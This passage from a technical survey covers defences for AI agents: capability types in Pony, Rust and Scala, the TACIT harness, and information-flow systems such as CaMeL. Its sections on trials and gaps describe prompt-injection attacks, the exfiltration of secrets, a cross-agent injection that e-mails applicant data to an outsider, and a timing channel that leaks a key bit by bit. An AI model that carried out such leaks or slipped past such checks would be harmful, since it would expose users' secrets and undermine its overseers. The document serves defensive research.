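| `val` | read | read | read | Yes |
| `box` | read | read and write | read | No |
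| `tag` | do neither | read and write | read and write | Yes |

The last column follows from the two before it. When an actor sends a reference to another actor, any aliases the sender keeps are now in a different actor from the reference it sent. Sending is safe only if the label allows the same things for aliases in the same actor as for aliases in other actors, as `iso`, `val` and `tag` do.

The two read-only labels also separate the ideas Boyland wanted to keep apart. `val` means nobody can change the object, and `box` means only that this holder can't. As in ReIm, a `ref` field is treated as `box` when code reads it through a `box` reference.

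Suppose one actor prepares a configuration and sends it to another:

```pony
let c: Config iso = recover iso Config end
agent.receive(consume c)
c.timeout = 5                 // rejected: `c` is no longer usable
```

`consume` takes the reference away from the sender. Without that rule, the sender could change the timeout after the receiver had checked it.

Pony's `tag` label denies its holder both reading and writing, but a holder of a `tag` reference to an actor can still send it messages. Actors normally refer to one another this way. If A and B were Pony actors, A could hold B as `tag` and send B a request to change C. Pony's labels prevent A and B from interfering with each other's memory, but they don't restrict what B does when it receives a request.

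### Newer work on borrowing

Rust tracks loans in a separate part of the compiler, the borrow checker, and a value's type stays the same while the value is on loan. A program therefore can't move a value that other code is borrowing. For example, Rust rejects a program that moves an open file into a function that will close it later if other code is still reading the file, even if the function will run only after the last read.

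Chen and colleagues record loans in a reference's type. Their calculus, a small model language for proofs, gives each reference a "borrowability" that records what the holder can do now and what it will regain. In the table, *a* is the lifetime of a loan, U means full ownership, and a minus sign marks what the owner has lent out.

| Reference to a file | Borrowability | Access now | Must its holder close the file? |
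|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, with nothing on loan | U | read and write | Yes |
| Shared borrow | a | read | No |
| Exclusive borrow | aᵐᵘᵗ | read and write | No |
| Owner during a shared borrow | U − a | read | Yes |
| Owner during an exclusive borrow | U − aᵐᵘᵗ | none | Yes |

When lifetime *a* ends, the type checker deletes "− a" or "− aᵐᵘᵗ" from the owner's type, and the owner regains full access. The program can move the owner's reference before then, because the type moves with it.

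The calculus also has a rule for reading one reference through another. Chen and colleagues use the example of a memory cell that contains a handle to the current log file. If code with a read-only borrow of the cell could read out the handle at full strength, it could close the log while the cell still pointed to it. When the inner reference is an owned or exclusive one, the result's access is therefore

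access(result) = min(access(outer), access(inner)), where none < read < write.

The result also expires no later than the loan through which the code read it. This is ReIm's table with a time limit added.

Chen and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that programs in the calculus are memory safe. They also searched the Rust project's public bug list for cases where the compiler wrongly accepts a program. Of 119 reports related to borrowing, 92 fell outside what the calculus models and 3 were duplicates. The calculus rules out the errors in all 24 remaining reports, 6 of which were still open on 21 October 2026. About half of the 92 excluded reports show the same kinds of gap through features the calculus leaves out, so the result covers only a core of the language.

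A team that relies on a type checker also relies on it having no bugs that let code break its rules. One open bug in the Rust compiler lets ordinary code break the shared-or-exclusive rule. A program calls `p.push(...)` to add an item to a list, and the compiler reserves an exclusive borrow of the list before the item is evaluated. While evaluating the item, the program takes a shared reference to the same list and points `p` at a different one. The compiler drops the reservation when `p` changes, so `push` alters the original list while the shared reference is still in use.

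*Pure Borrow* (Matsushita and Ishii, 2026) adds borrowing to the language Haskell as a library, without changing the compiler. Borrowing a value produces a borrower, used to change the value, and a lender, used to recover it later. A program can split the borrower of a list into borrowers for separate parts and let two threads change those parts at once. To recover the list, the program uses the lender with a token that exists only after the loan has ended. Chen and colleagues note that programmers must pass these tokens through the program and reclaim each lender by hand. Their own calculus also adds work, because programmers must mark where each lifetime begins and ends. Matsushita and Ishii present their formal work as progress towards a safety proof that is not yet finished.

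In both designs, a loan ends without revocation, because the checker ensures that no borrower remains. B could lend C to a helper function and be sure of regaining sole access afterwards. But a lifetime is a section of the program rather than a length of time, so if B wants the loan to end after ten minutes, something has to check the time while the program runs.

### Budgets that a program can't copy

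AgentCap's gateway has to add up all the workers' calls so that delegating a budget doesn't multiply it. Within one program, a compiler can prevent this multiplication.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a small Rust library for limiting what agents spend on calls to language models. Its `Budget` is an affine type, so a program can use each value at most once. Spending from a budget uses it up and returns a new one with the remainder. Splitting a budget uses it up and returns two that add up to the original, and merging uses up two budgets and returns one with their total.

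```rust
let (left, right) = budget.split(50, 50)?;
start(worker_1, left);
start(worker_2, right);
budget.spend(10);             // rejected: `split` used up `budget`
```

The type also has no copy operation, and only approved parts of the program can create a budget from nothing. Khan wrote nine short programs that break these rules in different ways, and the compiler rejected all nine.

The library, not the compiler, enforces the spending cap. Before each call, it estimates the highest likely cost and subtracts it from the budget, and it refuses the call if too little remains. The types prevent the budget from being copied, so another worker can't spend the same money.

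Khan ran three workers at once under a shared limit to see what the types add. One unit was $0.00001. Each call cost 23 units in the first four versions below, and the estimate was 31 units.

| Version | Limit | Trials that overspent | Workers that ran in each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
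| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |

In the version without a lock, each worker checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, so all three spent 69 units. Khan wrote the same mistake in Rust in three ways using the `Budget` type, and none of them compiled.

The careful Python version was just as safe, and at a limit of 60 it was more useful. It let one worker run, while splitting the limit gave each worker 20 units, less than the estimate, so none could start. Khan argues for the types because a programmer who forgets the lock gets an error message instead of overspending. The 30 trials of each version show how the mistake happens but not how often it would, because the model's setting made outcomes nearly identical every time. The last version also used a much shorter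 prompt, so its actual spending isn't comparable.

That last version relies on interior mutability, since all three workers change one locked budget through shared pointers. Rust makes each worker take the lock before touching the budget, but it can't check whether the worker holds the lock long enough. If the budget were a plain number, a programmer could take the lock to check the balance, release it, make the call, and take the lock again to record the cost. That program would compile, but it would overspend as the Python one did.

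Khan also collected 110 reports about agent budgets from 21 projects, and 63 of the reports described confirmed overspending. He classified 11 of the 110 as caused by delegation to several workers, although a second rater agreed only moderately with his classifications. None of the 21 projects was written in Rust, so their developers couldn't adopt the type without rewriting their code. A four-line Python counter did as well as the library for an agent working alone.

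He tried the library with one existing Rust framework, Rig, where it served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, spending $0.0404 of a $0.05 limit. The library stopped short of the limit because its default estimate reserves several times what a call costs. The estimate can also be too low when providers bill for a model's hidden reasoning, and the library has to accept the usage they report.

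### Code the compiler hasn't checked

These guarantees cover only code the compiler has checked. Some languages let code bypass the rules, as Rust does with blocks marked `unsafe`. Khan's library forbids such blocks. A team can also forbid them in its own code, but the libraries that code depends on may contain them.

A program sends a request to another machine as bytes, without the program's type information. If A's runtime holds C as read-only but sends the configuration service a token that permits writing, the service will accept a write because it can't check the type. Similarly, an affine budget can't be copied within one process, but once a program writes the amount into a message, the receiver has a number and the sender may still have the budget.

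If a token is stored as text, a read-only reference in ReIm or a `val` in Pony stops A from altering its characters, but still lets A copy them into a request.

The compiler also can't predict which handle a model will name, because that happens at run time, but it can check how the runtime responds. If the runtime gives read-only and writable handles different types, the code that serves read-only entries can't contain a write by mistake. B may still choose the wrong writable handle after reading a ticket.

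If A writes a program, the runtime can compile it under the same rules before running it, but borrowing restricts only the references that the program receives. A Rust function whose sole argument is a shared reference to N can still use the standard library to open C by its path and write to it with the account's rights. The function's type doesn't show this. Pony's standard library prevents it by requiring an authority value to open files. The program receives that value when it starts and passes it only to the code that needs it.

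## Types that record which capabilities a value can reach

Unlike Rust, the programming language Scala can show in a function's type which files and other resources the function may use, through an extension called capture checking. Each value's type lists the capabilities the value may hold on to, and the compiler rejects code that would make it hold any others. *Capturing Types* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Odersky and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying theory. According to Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*, the extension is still experimental but is expected to become stable soon.

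### Capture sets

Scala programmers can track any value as a capability, such as a file handle, an access token or a mutable variable. If `c` is a capability, `Folder^{c}` is the type of folders that may hold `c`. The part in braces is called the capture set. A plain `Folder` has an empty capture set and is called pure, because it holds no capabilities. `Folder^` is short for `Folder^{any}`, the type of folders that may hold any capability.

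In the release example, N stores a handle to C:

```scala
class Folder(config: Config^)
val n: Folder^{c} = Folder(c)      // c is the handle to C
```

Anyone who sees the type of `n` knows that the folder can provide access to C, without reading the code of `Folder`. This works at any depth, because an object's capture set covers the sets of all objects reachable through it.

For a function, the compiler works out the set from the body, by collecting the outside capabilities that the body uses:

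```scala
(s: String) => s.trim              // type: String -> String
(s: String) => out.write(s)        // type: String ->{out} Unit
```

The plain arrow marks a pure function, which holds no capability. It can't write to a file, send a request or print unless its caller passes it a capability as an argument. It can still throw an error or run forever. A double arrow, as in `String => Unit`, marks a function that may hold any capability. `Unit` means the function returns nothing useful.

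Traditional object-capability languages ban global capabilities because any code could use them. Scala can allow them because a function that prints through the global `Console.out` has `Console.out` in its capture set, and the compiler rejects it where a pure function is required.

A token stored as text is still plain data, so a folder that holds only strings is pure.

### When one set may stand for another

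A value can have a smaller capture set than the program asks for. In Scala's *Capture Checking Basics*, a set D covers a set C if at least one of these conditions holds for every capability c in C:

- c is in D.
- c is a parameter of a class, and D contains that class's `this`.
- c's own type has a capture set, and D covers that set.

The third condition handles capabilities built from other capabilities. Suppose `lg` is a logger that writes to the file `out`, so its type is `Logger^{out}`. Then {out} covers {lg}, because everything the logger can do to the outside world goes through `out`. With another capability `f`, the types of a value A line up like this, where `<:` means "can stand in for":

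A <: A^{lg} <: A^{out} <: A^{out, f} <: A^

The compiler also uses the third condition when a name goes out of scope. If a function creates `lg` and returns a value that holds it, the caller has no name for `lg`, so the compiler writes `out` in the result's type instead. A capture set is therefore an upper bound. The returned value might only be able to add log lines, even though its type allows for any use of the file.

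Plain capture sets can list only individual capabilities. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds classifiers, which let a type admit or exclude a whole kind of capability.

### A file-system handle smuggled out in a closure

Scala can use capture sets to lend a capability for the length of one block. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, give this example of a function that lends access to one directory:

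```scala
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

The function creates a `FileSystem`, runs the block with it and returns the block's result. T is the type of that result, which the compiler fills in for each call. An agent might try to keep the handle by returning a closure, a function that holds on to variables from the place where the program created it:

```scala
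val later = requestFileSystem("/notes") { fs =>    // line 1
  () => fs.access("release.txt").read()            // line 2
}                                                  // line 3
later()                                            // line 4
```

1. Line 1 introduces `fs`, which exists only inside the block. The variable `later` is outside, so its type can mention only capabilities visible there.
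2. Line 2 doesn't read the file. It creates a function that will read it when somebody calls it. The body uses `fs`, so the function's type is `() ->{fs} String`.
3. At line 3, this function becomes the block's result. T therefore has to be a function type whose capture set covers `fs`, but no set that the compiler can write outside the block does so. It rejects the program.
4. Line 4 never runs. Without the check, it would use the file system after the loan had ended.

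The compiler also rejects a block that assigns the closure to an outside variable, for the same reason. In one of Odersky and colleagues' tests, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from the block, and the compiler rejected that too.

If line 2 read the file at once and returned the text, the compiler would accept the program, because a string holds no capability.

### Secret text written out inside a map

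To control the text as well, Odersky and colleagues put it in a wrapper called `Classified`. In outline:

```scala
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The wrapper has no method that gives an agent the text. The agent can only pass a function to `map`, which applies the function to the hidden text and wraps the result again. The plain arrow requires the function to be pure. This requirement is called local purity because the rest of the program can still use its capabilities.

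Here is a program that tries to copy a secret into an ordinary file:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") { fs =>                             // line 1
  val secret = fs.access("secrets/key.txt").readClassified()      // line 2
  val out = fs.access("notes.txt")                                // line 3
  secret.map { key => out.write(key) }                            // line 4
}
```

1. Line 1 lends the program `fs`, as before.
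2. Line 2 reads the key, and `secret` has the type `Classified[String]`.
3. Line 3 opens an ordinary file. The handle comes from `fs`, so its type is `FileEntry^{fs}`.
4. On line 4, the function uses `out`, so its type is `String ->{out} Unit`. `map` requires `String -> U`, with an empty capture set. The empty set doesn't contain `out`, `out` isn't a class parameter, and its own set {fs} isn't empty. None of the three conditions holds, so the compiler rejects the program.

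Moving line 3 inside the function wouldn't help, because the function would then hold `fs`. The function couldn't call `requestFileSystem` itself either, because in the working system that call, like printing, needs a capability for input and output. The compiler would accept `secret.map { key => key.trim }`, and the trimmed key would still be in a wrapper.

### Read-only use of a mutable object

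For objects that can change, Scala separates full access from read-only access. If `c` is such an object, a capture set contains `c` when a value may change it and `c.rd` when a value may only read it. Scala's *Stateful Capabilities* explains how a programmer marks the methods that make changes with the word `update`:

```scala
class Config extends Mutable:
  private var seconds = 30
  def timeout: Int = seconds
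  update def setTimeout(s: Int): Unit = seconds = s

def inspect(c: Config): Unit =
  c.setTimeout(5)            // rejected: read-only
def change(c: Config^): Unit =
  c.setTimeout(5)            // accepted
```

For a class that extends `Mutable`, the type gives read-only access without `^` and full access with it. The function `() => c.timeout` has the capture set {c.rd}, and `() => c.setTimeout(5)` has {c}.

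The restriction also applies to objects reached through a read-only reference. For example, if a mutable folder has a field of type `Config^`, code that reaches the field through a read-only reference to the folder can't call `setTimeout` on it. ReIm's rule for fields has the same effect in Java. As in Javari, programmers can exempt a field from the restriction.

Read-only sets complicate the rule for when one type can replace another. A function that only reads `c` can replace one that may change it, so {c.rd} counts as the smaller set. But a reference with full access can replace a read-only reference, which would make {c.rd} the larger set. The compiler resolves this conflict by putting a hidden mark on read-only sets when they describe what a reference permits.

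None of this makes a file read-only. Odersky and colleagues' file handle has methods for reading, writing and deleting. None of these methods is marked `update`, so an agent that receives the handle can use them all. As in Rust, the team would need a separate type with only the reading methods.

### Safe mode

Ordinary Scala has features that let a program drop capabilities from a type. A cast, for instance, can relabel a function that writes to a file as pure. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a subset of the language for code that nobody has reviewed, with six restrictions:

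- no unchecked casts or pattern matches;
- no features from the library module for unsafe operations;
- no annotations that switch off checks;
- no reflection, which finds and calls code by name while the program runs;
- capture checking always on, including for changes to mutable objects;
- no global objects unless their own code is safe.

The last restriction stops submitted code from opening C by its path, which Rust allows. The standard library functions for doing this aren't on the approved list.

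Some useful library code, such as a cache that stores the results of a pure function, breaks the rules harmlessly. A programmer can check such code by hand and mark it `@assumeSafe`. The compiler then lets safe programs use the code without verifying that it is safe.

An error message can carry a secret, but safe mode still allows exceptions because division by zero or running out of memory can cause one almost anywhere. The software that runs the code catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap as classified.

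### TACIT, a harness for agents that write code

Odersky and colleagues built these ideas into TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), an MCP server to which agents submit Scala programs. The agent itself can be written in any language. When it submits a program:

1. The server compiles the program with capture checking, together with a library for files, commands and network access.
2. If the compiler finds an error, the server returns the error message and runs nothing. The agent can correct the program and try again.
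3. If the program compiles, the server runs it and returns the output. In a session, later programs can use the variables that earlier ones defined.

Some checks still happen while the program runs. The compiler ensures that a program holds a `FileSystem` when it opens a file, but the library checks whether the path is inside the permitted directory. The library also checks each command and network host against a permitted list.

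The design treats the cloud model behind the agent as an attacker that may cooperate fully with a thief. It also distrusts the agent's code and setup, the programs it submits, and everything it reads from files, tools and web pages. It trusts the compiler, the library, the software that runs accepted programs and, if the team uses one, a second language model for classified text.

An operator lists the directories that hold classified files, and the library wraps whatever a program reads from them. Anything the program prints goes to two output channels, one that the agent reads and one that appears only on the user's terminal. Ordinary text looks the same on both, but for classified text the agent's channel shows `Classified(****)` while the user sees the content.

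Suppose a user asks for a summary of a classified contract. The agent's program passes the wrapped contract to the trusted model, gets back a wrapped summary, and prints it for the user to read. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can compute the length with `map` and print it without learning the number.

The instructions in lampepfl's *TACIT* recommend switching off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web. Otherwise, even with the server installed, the agent can use those tools with the account's rights and without any compiler check. According to the instructions in March 2026, the server enforced safe mode by searching programs for forbidden patterns, and a move to the compiler's own safe mode was planned. A pattern search can miss an unsafe construction that nobody listed.

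### The trials with classified files

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. Some of the twelve user tasks were routine, such as listing the endpoints in a README, and others needed the secrets, such as summarising a classified incident report. The researchers paired each task with ten planted attacks in turn, for 120 trials. Some attacks were disguised as system instructions or described the secrets as test data, and others supplied ready-made Scala code for reading the files. In 11 more trials the user was the attacker, and either asked for secrets directly or posed as someone with authority.

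Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as ordinary strings. A trial counted as secure if the agent's output contained no secret content.

| | Sonnet, wrapped | Sonnet, unwrapped | MiniMax, wrapped | MiniMax, unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, planted attacks (120 trials) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
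| Secure, malicious users (11 trials) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Secure, all 131 trials | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| User tasks completed (120 trials) | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The wrapper didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Sonnet completed fewer tasks without it, though Odersky and colleagues think this may be an artefact of the setup. Sonnet often ran out of turns or time, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

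The zero is only limited evidence that the protection works. Sonnet leaked nothing in the 120 trials with planted attacks even when the secrets were ordinary strings, so its results there can't show that the compiler stopped any leaks. Without the wrapper, the two models leaked in 13 of 262 trials, which suggests that the wrapper had nothing to stop in most of the protected trials. Even 131 independent trials without a leak would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, and these trials were not independent because they reused the same tasks and attacks.

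The rule itself is a better reason to expect no leaks. The compiler rejects the program that writes out a key, whichever model wrote it and however persuasive the planted text was. The trials show that the working system applies this rule to the kinds of program the models wrote, and that models can do useful work under it. They don't rule out compiler bugs like those found in Rust's compiler, or a gap in the library that a determined attacker could find. There are machine-checked proofs for the basic type system, and *What's in the Box* (2025) gives a formal model of the current checker. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode's guarantees still lack a proof.

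The trials also depended on correct labels. If someone saves a password outside the listed directories, the library returns it as an ordinary string.

### The AgentDojo port

Odersky and colleagues also moved AgentDojo's four office and travel settings to TACIT. They ran 963 trials with planted instructions on each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, and one attack succeeded. The user had asked o4-mini-high to book a hotel, and that hotel's reviews contained a planted recommendation for a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. The policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user, so the types did not block the answer.

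The attacks in the other results seem more likely to have failed because the agent never read the hostile text than because of purity. A second model read the text and could only return a string. Agents sometimes need side effects inside `map`. To pay a bill whose account number is in a classified file, an agent has to send the money from inside `map`, because the number isn't available anywhere else. The agents' instructions in this test warn that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, and the function for sending money takes an ordinary string and lists no capability.

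Agents using TACIT completed 40% to 69% of user tasks, depending on the setting and model. Odersky and colleagues call this comparable to CaMeL, a system that tracks data while a program runs. In the workspace setting, though, o4-mini-high completed 52.86% of tasks with TACIT and 81.4% with CaMeL.

### What typed programs cost in completed tasks

An agent under TACIT has to write correct Scala instead of making simple tool calls. To measure how this affects performance, Odersky and colleagues used tau2-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers, and averaged ten runs per task.

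| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scala did slightly better every time. The researchers credit the clearer structure of the results and the compiler's error messages. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs needed retries, and those programs averaged 1.06 to 1.39 retries.

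The functions in this test, such as one for cancelling a reservation, take and return plain data. The scores are therefore evidence that the models can write typed Scala, but only weak evidence of how well they handle capabilities. SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, tests capability handling more directly because the agent has to use TACIT's library to access files and run commands. MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% of the bugs with that library and 43.3% with ordinary tools.

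*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same laboratory, did worse. It lets a program contain calls such as `agent[Int]("count the open tickets")`. When the program reaches the call, a model writes code for it, and the compiler checks the code as if a programmer had written it at that spot. On 392 tau2-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% this way and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par. The compiler rejected 22.4% of that model's programs in the retail setting, and 89% of those written by a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in the telecom setting.

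### Leaks the types don't stop

A pure function's running time can still depend on a secret. An agent could submit a function that runs for a second if the first bit of a key is 1 and stops at once if it is 0, then time the response. Repeating this for each bit would reveal a 128-bit key in 128 calls. Odersky and colleagues exclude such timing channels from their guarantee, along with leaks through whether a program finishes. The trials covered only the agent's output, so they would not have detected a timing leak.

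External commands are a wider gap, because the compiler can't check a program written in another language. The library's example list of permitted commands includes `python`. An agent with that permission could write a Python script and run it with the server account's rights, including any right to C. Even `cat`, which prints a file, could return a classified file as an ordinary string. A strict mode blocks file commands like `cat`, but only if the operator switches it on. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting a short list of specific commands, such as `git diff`, and running the whole server in a sandbox.

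The library's developers can also make mistakes in code they mark as safe by hand. If someone marks a function as safe but forgets that it logs its argument, a pure function could call it and log a secret. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines, so a careful reviewer could read all of it, but each team adds functions for its own tools.

The trusted model is one of these exceptions. Programs can call it without a capability, as if it were a pure function, although it may run as a separate service. The team must make sure it keeps no record of what it reads. TACIT's settings accept the address of any service with a compatible interface, so an operator who enters a cloud provider's address sends the classified text there. The trusted model also reads any instructions planted in that text. Those instructions can't make it send the secret to the agent, but they could make it write a false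 summary, which the user would see on the secure channel.

### Sub-agents and separate agents

Odersky and colleagues expect their approach to extend to several agents, because an outer agent could give a sub-agent some of its own capabilities and the compiler would reject code that used any others. They left a full evaluation for later. LACUNA shows how this could work inside one program. The code for a nested `agent` call can use only the capabilities in scope at the call, so a programmer narrows a sub-agent's rights by placing the call where fewer capabilities are in scope. A trusted local model called inside `map` can write new code after receiving the secret, but the compiler still requires that code to be pure.

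The release example has two separate agents, and tickets don't carry type information. If N is a classified directory, the compiler stops A from copying a password from N into queue Q, because the function that writes the ticket would have to hold the handle to Q. For the same reason, the compiler also blocks every useful ticket that includes text from N. If N is an ordinary directory, a customer's request can still reach C through a ticket, because B holds the handle to C and B's program compiles.

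## Controlling where data goes as well as who may act

An agent that can read one resource and write to another can copy data between them. Narrowing its rights doesn't prevent this unless it loses one of the two. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a sensitive file as leaked if an agent can both read it and write to an outside network connection. Its remedy lets an agent start with both rights but blocks it from writing to outside connections once it has read the file.

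As stated, that rule applies to each agent separately. If queue Q is a local file, A can copy a password from folder N into a ticket, and B can send the password out without opening N.

### Four rules for copied data

The can-share test covers only rights. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) also covers the transfer of information. A *de jure* transfer gives the user the right to read the information, while a *de facto* transfer gives the user only the information, usually as a copy. Völp (2007) adds in lecture slides that a right gives access to up-to-date contents, whereas a de facto transfer depends on whoever passes the data on.

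Four further take-grant rules describe de facto transfer. Each one covers data that goes from z to y and then from y to x. At each step, either the sender writes the data or the receiver reads it, which makes four combinations:

| Rule | From z to y | From y to x | Which must be subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | z writes to y | x reads y | z and x |
| Pass | y reads z | y writes to x | y |
| Spy | y reads z | x reads y | y and x |
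| Find | z writes to y | y writes to x | z and y |

Each of these four rules adds an implicit edge, x ⇢ z: r, which means that data from z can reach x. An implicit edge can serve as a read edge in another of these rules, but not in take or grant, because it gives x no right.

### From the queue to the configuration

Suppose the team uses the plain text queue and a folder that returns only data. The can-share test shows that A can't gain write access to C. The data rules give a different answer about A's text:

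1. *Post.* A writes Q and B reads Q, so B ⇢ A: r.
2. *Pass.* B reads A, by step 1, and writes C, so C ⇢ A: r.

Whatever A writes in Q can therefore reach C, although no right has moved. Two more steps extend the path back to the folder:

3. *Spy.* B reads A, and A reads N, so B ⇢ N: r.
4. *Pass.* B reads N, by step 3, and writes C, so C ⇢ N: r.

A customer's e-mail in N can therefore end up in the configuration. Nothing flows from C back to A, because B cannot write anywhere that A can read, and the graph has no take or grant edge for setting up a drop box.

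The rules treat every subject as if it copies everything it can. They give the same result for a useful ticket as for a hostile one, so a team that blocked every path the rules identify would have to close the ticket queue. A more selective control has to track particular pieces of data.

### Labels for secrecy and integrity

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label wherever the data goes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, a small programming language for agents, build labels from two marks, S for secret and U for untrusted. Data with the empty label is public and trusted. If a destination accepts labels up to m, data with label ℓ may go there when ℓ ⊆ m. A value computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels, which contains every mark that any input had:

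ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ ∪ ℓ₂

The S mark concerns secrecy (who may learn the data), and the U mark concerns integrity (what the data may influence). Suppose N contains a customer's e-mail and a password, and customers can read Q. The team sets Q to accept at most {U} and C to accept at most {S}.

| Data | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket based on the e-mail | {U} | Q accepts it |
| Ticket based on the e-mail and the password | {U, S} | Q rejects it |
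| Address that B copies from the first ticket | {U} | C rejects it |

The integrity check protects C here. A secrecy check alone would let the customer's address into C, because the address is not secret. The secrecy check protects the password in N.

For this to work, the label has to stay attached to the ticket. If Q stores only the text, B's runtime must treat every ticket as untrusted, including those the team wrote.

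Language models make labelling harder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a model's context is a single stream of text from several sources, so a runtime can't tell which source shaped an answer. The cautious choice is to label each answer with the join of all the labels in the context, but then Q will reject all of A's tickets once A has read both the e-mail and the password. The paper suggests softer labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input, though these estimates can be wrong.

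### A fixed program in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. This planning model writes a Python program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. A second model reads untrusted text and returns values but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and checks a policy before each tool call.

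For A, the program might look like this:

```python
notes = read_folder("N")                                      # line 1
seconds = ask_reader("Which timeout do they want?", notes)    # line 2
create_ticket("Q", "New timeout: " + seconds)                 # line 3
```

An instruction hidden in the notes can corrupt `seconds`, but it can't add a fourth line to the program, because the planner finished writing it before anything opened the folder.

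The interpreter also attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls this record a capability, although it isn't a handle and gives nobody the right to act. `seconds` inherits the record of `notes`. Before line 3 runs, a policy can check that everyone who reads Q may also read N. A policy for C could require the new value to come from a trusted source. *SPA* (2026) observes that such policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't, but that security then depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

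Other teams' tests show that CaMeL protects strongly against attacks but leaves many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but when run without attacks, the adapted version completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 harmless runs without policies and 18 with them. No attack succeeded in any completed run with policies. Without policies, one attack succeeded in 240 completed runs with GPT-5.2, and four succeeded in 382 with another model, MiMo-v2.5.

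Two of those five successes involved a task in which the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could perform whichever action the file named. The attacker could therefore choose among the program's actions, even though nobody altered the program during the run.

### One agent's data as another's instruction

CaMeL's separation can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system from an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants, but the database contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider.

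1. The database agent returned the records, and its planner never saw them.
2. The orchestrator's program had the records summarised, and its planner never saw them either.
3. The program then inserted the summary into a request to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent's planner read the whole request as its user's instruction, and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

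Similarly, A handles the customer's words in a ticket in Q as data, but B reads them as a request.

In multi-CaMeL, the researchers' repair, an agent sends its instruction and its data in separate fields. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on any tool's output. A could send the fixed text "set the timeout to the attached value" and attach the number, so B's planner would never read anything from N. The number could still be 5000, so C would also need a policy or a range check. The repair applies to agents that call other agents as tools, so the team would have to build an equivalent for its queue.

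The researchers ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so its results can't show any security benefit, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. The loss was smaller for the two strongest models.

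### Two checks in Agent libOS

Agent libOS lets the model that chooses actions read untrusted text, and checks the actions it then requests. Zhang gives one formula for operations and another for data. In slightly simplified notation, process p may make request r only if

OpAdmit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ cap(p, r) ∧ ceiling(p, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

The six conditions are:

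- *live*: the process is still active;
- *cap*: it holds a capability for this operation on this resource;
- *ceiling*: the request stays within any limits set for the current task;
- *policyOrHuman*: a fixed policy or a person approves;
- *budget*: enough of the process's allowance remains;
- *primitive*: the request goes through the runtime's own function for that type of resource.

All six must hold, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability.

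If the request would send data x to a destination s, it must also pass

FlowAdmit(p, r, x, s) = sources(x) = V ∧ labels(V) = ℓ ∧ (clear(s, ℓ) ∨ consume(release(p, x, s, V, ℓ))) ∧ integrity(ℓ) ≥ minIntegrity(r)

Here V is the exact set of source versions behind the data. The runtime combines their labels into ℓ by keeping the highest secrecy and the lowest integrity. The destination must have clearance for ℓ, or the runtime must use up a one-time release from a person. The data must also meet the operation's minimum integrity. A registry under the operator's control records which destinations are trustworthy, so the model can't mark a destination as trustworthy itself.

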